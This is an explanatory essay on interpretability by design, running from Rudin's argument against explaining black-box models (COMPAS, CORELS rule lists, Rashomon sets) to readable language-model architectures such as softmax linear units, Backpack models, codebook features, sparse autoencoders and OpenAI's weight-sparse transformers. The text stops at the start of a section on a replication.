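# Interpretability by design: training models to be understandable instead of explaining them afterward

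## Rudin's 2019 case against explaining black boxes

Interpretability by design is the thesis that developers should build AI models people can understand, instead of training models nobody can understand and explaining them afterward. The idea is older than modern AI, since statisticians have long fitted small decision trees and short formulas partly because people can read them. Its best-known recent statement is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop relying on explanations of black boxes and use readable models.

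A post hoc explanation is an account of a finished model produced by a separate tool. LIME, for example, perturbs an input, records how the output changes, and lists the features that mattered most. A model is interpretable by design if its architecture or training makes its own computation, or a stated part of it, readable. The two can look alike because both put something readable next to a prediction. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. Removing a rule from a rule list changes some predictions, while discarding a LIME report leaves them all the same.

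The survey's test is fairly lenient. It admits hybrid designs in which some information bypasses the readable part through a side channel, so a model can pass even when much of its computation happens outside that part. Passing therefore doesn't establish how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

### What goes wrong with explanations

Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the black box on every possible input, it could replace the original. So if the black box is needed, the imitation must be wrong on some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and a defendant or patient has no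 way of knowing whether their case is one of them.

This argument comes close to proving that no explanation of a black box can be perfect, but it doesn't show how large the error has to be. An explanation that agrees with the black box 99.9% of the time could still be good enough for some people.

Rudin also argues that even when an explanation model gives nearly all the same answers as the original, it may do so for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race as a stand-in for them and predict the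 scores well even if COMPAS itself doesn't use race. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

Explanations also leave things out. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

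Rudin's remaining complaints are practical. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. The score also depends on more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a survey is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Adding an explanation model doesn't prevent these mistakes, and it gives the court a second model to troubleshoot.

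### A rule list against the COMPAS score

Rudin's alternative for this case fits on an index card. An algorithm called CORELS, which she developed with colleagues, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies person }i]\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where *f* is the list, *n* the number of people in the training data and size the number of rules. The constant λ sets the price of a rule. At λ = 0.005, another rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS computes a lower bound on how well any extension of a partial list could do, and drops the whole branch if that bound is worse than the best list so far. When it stops, it has a certificate that no list in the space it searched scores better. For data from Broward County,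 Florida, it found this:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rule 1 does not apply to a hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offenses, but rule 2 does, so the prediction is an arrest, and nothing else about him affects it. His lawyer can check this in a few seconds. If one of the offenses turns out to be someone else's, he has one prior, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies, and the prediction changes to no arrest. The lawyer can also argue that the age cutoff is arbitrary, since the same record would yield the opposite prediction on his 24th birthday. COMPAS would return only a score from 1 to 10, with no rules for the lawyer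 to check or challenge.

Rudin's essay calls the two equally accurate without giving figures. They are in the CORELS paper: Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 people, repeatedly fitting lists on nine tenths of them and testing on the rest. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new arrest. With standard deviations of nearly two points across the ten tests, that is a tie. (The lists in those tests have slightly different age bands from the one above, and some have a fourth rule.)

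The tie is between two weak predictors. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. COMPAS is also a poor stand-in for complex machine learning. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Another result from Angelino and colleagues bears more directly on her thesis. They ran eight other algorithms on the same data, including random forests, which average many decision trees, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy among them.

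The short list doesn't make the prediction fair either, because, like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But since the list uses only age, sex and prior offenses, a reader can see that this probably happens because Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had longer records.

### Why a simple model probably exists

One county's arrest records could be a fluke. Rudin's general claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for things like age or income. A loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO makes a good test, because the company released it in 2018 for a contest whose organizers assumed that entrants would need a black box and asked them to explain it afterward. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues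 (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on it:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% |

The differences are about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which took eight seconds to find, reaches about 72%.

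Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon set, which consists of all the models that predict about as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple models. Rudin and colleagues derive a minimum number of them by assuming that every model in a complex class lies within some small distance δ of a model in a simple class contained in the complex one. They then fit as many balls of radius δ as possible in the Rashomon set, with centers at least 2δ apart. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple, accurate models as there are balls.

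Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. When the outcome is partly random, as rearrest and loan default are, a complex model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data and does badly on new cases. The analyst notices this and restricts the search to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about δ, which is plausible for tables, where a shallow tree can replace a deep one. Most of the evidence comes from Rudin's own group, but one older case is independent. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights, and that Breiman dismissed the result as an exception.

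The models in the Rashomon set for the FICO data differ in which variables they rely on. Scrambling one variable, the share of available credit a borrower has used, raises the error measure of logistic regression by 23% but leaves that of the additive model unchanged. A readable model therefore shows only how it makes its own predictions, not how another accurate model makes the same ones. It may also be a poor guide to why people default.

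### Images, text and the critics

For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks rather than small decision trees. Chen, Li and Tao introduced these networks with her group in *This Looks Like That* (2018). An ordinary image network feeds a final stage that, during training, selects parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new picture, the network scores how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the predicted species. The prototypes pass the survey's test because the network uses them to make its prediction. However, the similarity scores come from earlier layers that are as opaque as those in any other image network, so a person can see that two throats were scored as similar without learning which features produced the score.

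Chen and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. That figure may be too high, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the original code let accuracy on the test pictures influence training, which tends to inflate results. The design still seems sound, because the 2023 variant, tuned on separate pictures, outperformed the original.

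Rudin's position on text has changed. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) wrote that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep networks. A few years later, in a statement to the US Senate titled *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin listed language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that nobody yet knows how to build a readable large language model because the field has not worked out what readability would mean for one.

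In her 2025 paper, Rudin ties the Rashomon argument to noise and argues that it need not apply in vision and language, where the input determines the right answer. That description fits recognizing a chair in a photograph, but it fits language models less well, since they train by predicting the next word and the preceding words rarely determine it. Noise alone therefore can't explain where the Rashomon argument stops applying. The assumption about δ is a likelier explanation, because nobody has found a class of small, readable models that comes close to what a large language model does.

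Zachary Lipton had already raised a different objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which denies that linear models are readable simply because they are linear. Nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs in their head, or say what each input means when there are only a few but they are heavily engineered. In a passage quoted in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), he writes that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton is right about the model classes, but his objection is less damaging to Rudin's case because her method penalizes size, using the term λ·size(*f*) to keep lists from becoming unwieldy.

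*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) also offers a formal answer to Lipton. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer, and proves, under standard assumptions, that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. But Lipton was talking about a person's effort, which this definition doesn't measure.

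The direct replies to Rudin argue that explanations are useful even though they are approximate. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on them anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when saliency maps accompanied its output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an account of one decision can reveal details that a global account misses. Hatherley and colleagues also report unfavorable findings. Some explanation methods produced reassuring pictures for untrained networks, and in some experiments explanations made people rely on the AI more.

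Much of this disagreement is about what explanations are for. If the aim is better diagnosis, an approximate explanation that helps doctors is useful. The radiology result supports using one, but it doesn't show that an equally accurate readable model would have helped them less. Rudin's case is much stronger when the aim is to contest a decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds that even simple datasets allow many conflicting explanations of the same decision, with no principled way to choose among them. A lender could therefore choose the one that makes its decision look best.

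### Background for language models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which training has set, and applies simple nonlinear functions. A neuron is one unit of this arithmetic, and an activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes inside itself for a given input. At the end, every token in the vocabulary gets a score, its logit. If token *i* has logit *z_i*, its probability of coming next is

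$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss is the average of −log *p* for the correct token, measured on text that the developers held back from training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Lower loss tends to go with better performance across tasks, so researchers estimate how much a readable design reduces performance by training it and an ordinary model under similar conditions and comparing the two losses.

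Rudin's rule list has named inputs, which a language model lacks. Single neurons, the obvious place to look for concepts such as French or sarcasm, often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Gao and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues (2022), for this hypothesis.

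Two neurons can represent three concepts if the activations (1, 0) stand for concept A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C, which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. To test for A, a later layer measures how far the current activations point in A's direction. The result is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is, so A is easy to distinguish from the others. If A and B occur together, the measurement for A drops to 0.5, which makes the test less precise, but this matters little when concepts rarely coincide. The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, and someone watching only that neuron cannot tell B from C.

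The most common remedy, a sparse autoencoder, is applied after training. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This sum only approximates the activations, so Rudin's original complaint applies again. The readable copy differs from the model somewhere, and a reader can't easily tell where.

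## Backpack and codebook language models, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, several groups tried to avoid approximate copies by training language models with readable parts. They all started from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with feedforward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the neurons.

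### Softmax linear units

The AI company Anthropic made the smallest change. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The usual function treats every neuron separately, while the new one makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

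The fraction is neuron *i*'s share of the total, and the largest inputs take nearly all of it. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept therefore keeps its strength if it has its own neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over many, which encourages the model to learn one neuron per concept during training.

With the function alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalization step, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the spread. With that step, models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) performed like ordinary models whose size was within 5% of theirs.

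Three of the researchers measured readability by reading the text that most strongly activated each of several hundred neurons. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and counted it as readable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of those activations. The share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 50-billion-parameter model. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the increase was smaller there, though they suggest that larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes.

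The normalization step also seems to have undone part of the benefit. It rescales small activations, so it can restore the spread-out concepts that the new function had shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and found that after normalization many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the performance figures, which recovered once overlapping concepts could pass through again. The readability scores did not reflect this problem because they used activations from before normalization. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the scores, because a neuron with one meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active.

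### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, left the neurons alone and made the last step of the computation readable. An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers that depends on the whole text in a complicated way, and converts that list into logits. A Backpack builds the list by adding up fixed pieces. Each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each token) has *k* sense vectors, which stay the same wherever the word appears. The main experiments use *k* = 16. The output at position *i* is

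$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

where *C(x_j)_ℓ* is sense *ℓ* of the *j*th word and *α_ℓij* is its weight, which is never negative. Multiplying by a fixed matrix *E* turns the output into logits, and because this step is linear, the logits are a weighted sum too:

$$E^\top o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,E^\top C(x_j)_\ell$$

Each sense therefore has a fixed list of scores, one for every possible next token. The context determines only the list's weight.

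Suppose one sense of "nurse" scores +2 for "she" and −1 for "he". If a sentence gives this sense a weight of 0.5, the sense adds 1 to the logit of "she" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "he", a gap of 1.5. If nothing else in the sentence favors either pronoun, "she" is *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as "he". A weight of 0.1 would reduce the gap to 0.3, and a weight of 0 would remove it. Setting the sense vector itself to zero removes the gap in every sentence without changing any weights, because the model computes the weights from the words and not from the senses.

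Training does not specify what each sense should represent, but a given sense number tends to play a similar role across words. Sense 12 favors related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", and sense 3 favors likely next words, such as "cutter" for "pizza".

Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks on about 52 billion tokens of web text, and compared each with an ordinary transformer of the same size as the one inside it. Perplexity, the measure they report, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

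| Ordinary transformer | Perplexity | Backpack containing one that size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 34.4 | 40 million | 31.5 |
| 70 million | 24.5 | 100 million | 23.5 |
| 124 million | 20.2 | 170 million | 20.1 |

The largest pair has nearly equal losses, about 3.01 and 3.00, but the Backpack needs 37% more parameters and takes 1.4 times as long to run. At equal size, the ordinary transformer would probably do better. Interpolating between the two larger transformers suggests that one with 100 million parameters would reach a perplexity of about 22, compared with 23.5 for the Backpack of that size. On other tests, the largest Backpack was better at predicting the last word of passages that require long context (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (76.3% against 81.9%).

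The senses hold a lot of information about words. On a standard test that compares similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs, the best Backpack measure had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the word vectors of GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters. For verbs, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.37. GPT-J does most of its processing after it looks up its word vectors, so these results don't mean that the Backpack understands words better.

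The gender experiment resembles the invented example. Sense 10 of "nurse" scores +11.62 for "She" and −13.38 for "himself", while sense 10 of "developer" scores −15.27 for "She". Hewitt and colleagues put 40 occupation words into prompts such as "My CEO said that" and measured how many times more likely the favored pronoun was than the other. An unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack's average was 4.34. It fell to 2.88 when they removed sense 10 from the occupation word, and to 2.16 when they fitted the amount of removal to each occupation. A similar edit to the ordinary transformer's word vectors reduced its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The edit is more effective in a Backpack, but the remaining ratio of 2.88 means much of the bias comes from other senses or other words.

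Hewitt and colleagues also edited facts in the model. They subtracted the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that pointed toward "Apple" and added a matching amount of "HP". The edited model then wrote that "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy" in a passage about the MacBook. They show a few such samples but give no success rate. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) later automated this kind of editing by training the sense vectors further on a small set of examples.

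The main limit of the design is that an ordinary, opaque transformer computes the weights *α*. In the largest Backpack, this transformer accounts for 124 million of the 170 million parameters. A reader can see exactly what each sense adds to the logits, and that sense 10 of "nurse" received a weight of 0.5, but can't see why it received that weight. Much of the model's behavior depends on these weights. A word such as "not" cannot reverse the scores of another word's sense, so the transformer has to recognize the negation and shift weight to other senses. Hewitt and colleagues note that with enough different senses, a sufficiently complex network could combine them into almost any output. They don't call Backpacks inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

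Hewitt and colleagues were unable to train a Backpack larger than 170 million parameters. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained one with 134 million parameters. It got a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a 104-million-parameter transformer, and training was also less stable. The survey by Gao and colleagues, which covers work up to late 2025, describes the follow-up work on Chinese and on model editing but no larger Backpack.

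### Codebook features

Codebooks make activations inside the network readable, which Backpacks are not designed to do. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave parts of a transformer a learned list of vectors called codes, typically 10,000 of them. The model replaces each activation from these parts with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction.

For instance, if the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and *k* = 1, the activations (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, −0.1) both become (1, 0). Later layers receive the same input in either case, so small differences between activations can't carry hidden information, as they could with softmax linear units. A choice of 8 codes from 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a list of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

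Replacing activations with codes makes training harder. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each number would change the loss. A small change to an activation usually doesn't change which codes are chosen, so the gradient through that step is zero and earlier layers learn nothing. Tamkin and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the activation had passed through the step unchanged. They also add a penalty for the distance between the activation and the codes that replace it.

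The cleanest test of codebooks uses an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each with ten possible next states. A four-layer transformer reads the state numbers digit by digit and predicts what comes next. Its feedforward layers have only 128 neurons each, too few to give each of the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it its own neuron. With codebooks, many of these combinations got their own codes. When a code for a particular state was active, that state was present 97.1% of the time on average, against 70.5% for the best matching neuron. Replacing the active codes in the feedforward layers with those for another state changed the predictions almost entirely to the ones for that state, which is good evidence that the network uses the codes to represent the states they match.

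However, the model in this test used one code at a time and followed the machine's rules in only 64% of the steps it generated, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 96%, but a reader then has to interpret 128 codes at once.

For real text, Tamkin and colleagues used a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million on Wikipedia articles. The results for the larger model show the cost most clearly:

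| Model on Wikipedia text | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention, 64 codes at a time | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on attention, 8 codes at a time | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on feedforward layers, 100 codes at a time | 3.03 | 42.5% |

The 8-code model, used for most of the paper's analysis, predicts about as accurately as an ordinary model well under half its size. It also runs at about half the speed of the original, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. Its codebooks are only on the attention layers, so its feedforward layers are as opaque as before.

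Some of the codebook model's codes respond to months, to names starting with B, or to whole topics. Switching on football codes while the model wrote raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, or to 95% when those codes replaced all the others in the relevant attention heads (parallel units in an attention layer). In the story model, codes for fire raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The scoring was a crude keyword search that counted both "player" and "league" as football. The steering clearly works, but Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that looked readable, and they report that many codes in the larger model had no comprehensible meaning.

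The researchers inserted codebooks into already trained models and finetuned the whole network. When they started the 24-layer model from random weights instead, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 38.5%, but they didn't tune that version carefully and trained it only for the length of the short finetuning run. Finetuning resembles post hoc work because it starts with a black box somebody else trained. But the finished model computes its output through the codes, so it passes the survey's test for interpretability by design. What the codes show about the new model may not be true of the original, so a developer would have to deploy the new model, and accept its lower accuracy, to benefit.

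The largest codebook model in the study has 410 million parameters, and Gao and colleagues' survey still lists the method's behavior at larger scales as an open question.

### Why Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders

By October 2023 Anthropic had given up on removing mixed meanings through architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models with very sparse activations, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still had mixed meanings, even though allowing only one active neuron rules out superposition, in which concepts overlap across several neurons.

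Their explanation is that the prediction loss rewards mixing. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present, for a loss of 0. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The average is ¾ × 1.10, or about 0.82.
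- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training minimizes the loss, so it favors a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning.

The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it has more features than neurons. With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own and reach a loss of zero. Real text probably contains more useful features than any practical network has neurons, so there is likely some pressure toward mixing, but its strength depends on how scarce neurons are. The codebook experiments also suggest this pressure. In the later layers of the state-machine model, different states often shared a code, and states that shared one tended to have similar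 next-digit predictions. Merging such states does little harm to the model's predictions, but it leaves the reader with a code that has several meanings.

The argument counts most against designs like softmax linear units, which make activations sparser and rely on training to produce readable concepts. It counts less against Backpacks, because a sense with mixed meanings still has a visible and exact effect on the logits. It doesn't rule out designs that add a separate training objective for readable concepts. Bricken and colleagues also don't report testing sparse connections between neurons, which OpenAI tried in 2025.

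A sparse autoencoder has a different objective. Its approximation of a list of activations *x* has the form

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where *b* is a constant, each *d_i* is a learned direction standing for one feature, and *f_i(x)* is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Under squared error, a feature with one meaning need not do worse than a mixed one, so the incentive in the four-feature example can disappear.

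Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its autoencoder produced a closely matching feature. When they shuffled the transformer's weights, the autoencoder produced mostly features for single tokens and others they couldn't interpret, so the interpretable features seem to reflect something the model learned.

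Replacing the feedforward layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The dictionary's size also partly determines which concepts a reader sees. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three.

A later paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, points out another problem. Each feature typically combines an enormous number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A circuit, the set of parts inside a model that carries out one task, is therefore hard to trace because it can become too large to analyze.

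## Weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over their circuits, 2025 to 2026

Circuits in ordinary transformers are hard to trace partly because almost every neuron connects to everything around it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of those connections during training. (They work at OpenAI, and Leo Gao is not the Gao who led the survey.)

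The OpenAI models are small transformers trained on Python code. In any transformer, each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in this list is called a channel. A neuron in an ordinary model reads from and writes to every channel. In the sparsest OpenAI models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron connects to just a few channels.

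After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of four, (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6) becomes (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6). The next step also updates the zeroed weights, so one of them can replace a kept weight if its absolute value becomes larger. Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero and lowers the limit gradually, usually over the first half of the run. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations.

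Spreading a concept over many channels now uses up many of the limited nonzero weights, so training should favor compact representations. The model can also have many more neurons without more nonzero weights, as long as the limit stays the same. The extra neurons should weaken the pressure Bricken and colleagues described for each neuron to represent several concepts.

### Two circuits

Even a very sparse model is too large to read whole. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They learned a mask that keeps or removes each node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. The mask minimizes

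$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of nodes kept})$$

Pruning fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training text, so the node carries no information about the current prompt. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The pruning objective has the same form as Rudin's objective for rule lists, but there is no proof that the resulting circuit is the smallest possible.

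One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens that match best. The first neuron supplies the key, so the layer finds the opening quote. The second supplies the value, so the layer copies the quote's type to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

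Another task is to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, two. The circuit for this task has 7 nodes and 4 edges, after the researchers merged some redundant parts by hand. One channel detects open brackets, an attention head averages its value over the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. The detector averages 0.1 over a flat list of ten tokens, so the circuit predicts one closing bracket. It averages 0.2 over a nested list of ten tokens with two open brackets, so the circuit predicts two. But it also averages 0.1 over a nested list of 20 tokens with two open brackets, so the circuit should wrongly predict one. A stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

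Both attacks worked. The long lists fooled the full, unpruned model and ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across all the training text. The bracket circuit has hundreds of such edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace its mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

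### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. If the model's size is fixed, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, probably because those weights can go in more places.

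Weight-sparse transformers require far more additional computation than Backpacks or codebooks. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Zero weights save little time on current hardware, because graphics chips are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers and slow at picking out scattered values. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks, compared with about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

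The researchers also had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

The paper is the best-known recent example of interpretability by design, but Leo Gao's forum announcement of it (2025) says that OpenAI will probably never pretrain frontier models this way. The goal is to completely understand one moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels, and asked how the method would scale. In a short post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need for interpretable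 pretraining a downside of the approach, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

"Bridges" are OpenAI's attempt to apply the method to existing models. The researchers train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with learned translations between their activations before every attention and feedforward layer. They train the translations to be accurate, and they also train hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other to match the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one.

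In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit for predicting a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. A bridge turns the sparse model into a post hoc explanation of the dense one, and that explanation can be wrong in the same ways as a sparse autoencoder.

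### Drori's replication

The sparse weights are part of the original model, but a pruned circuit is a second, smaller model made from it afterward. Rudin's warning about imitations therefore applies to the circuit, which could give the right answers for different reasons than the original model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

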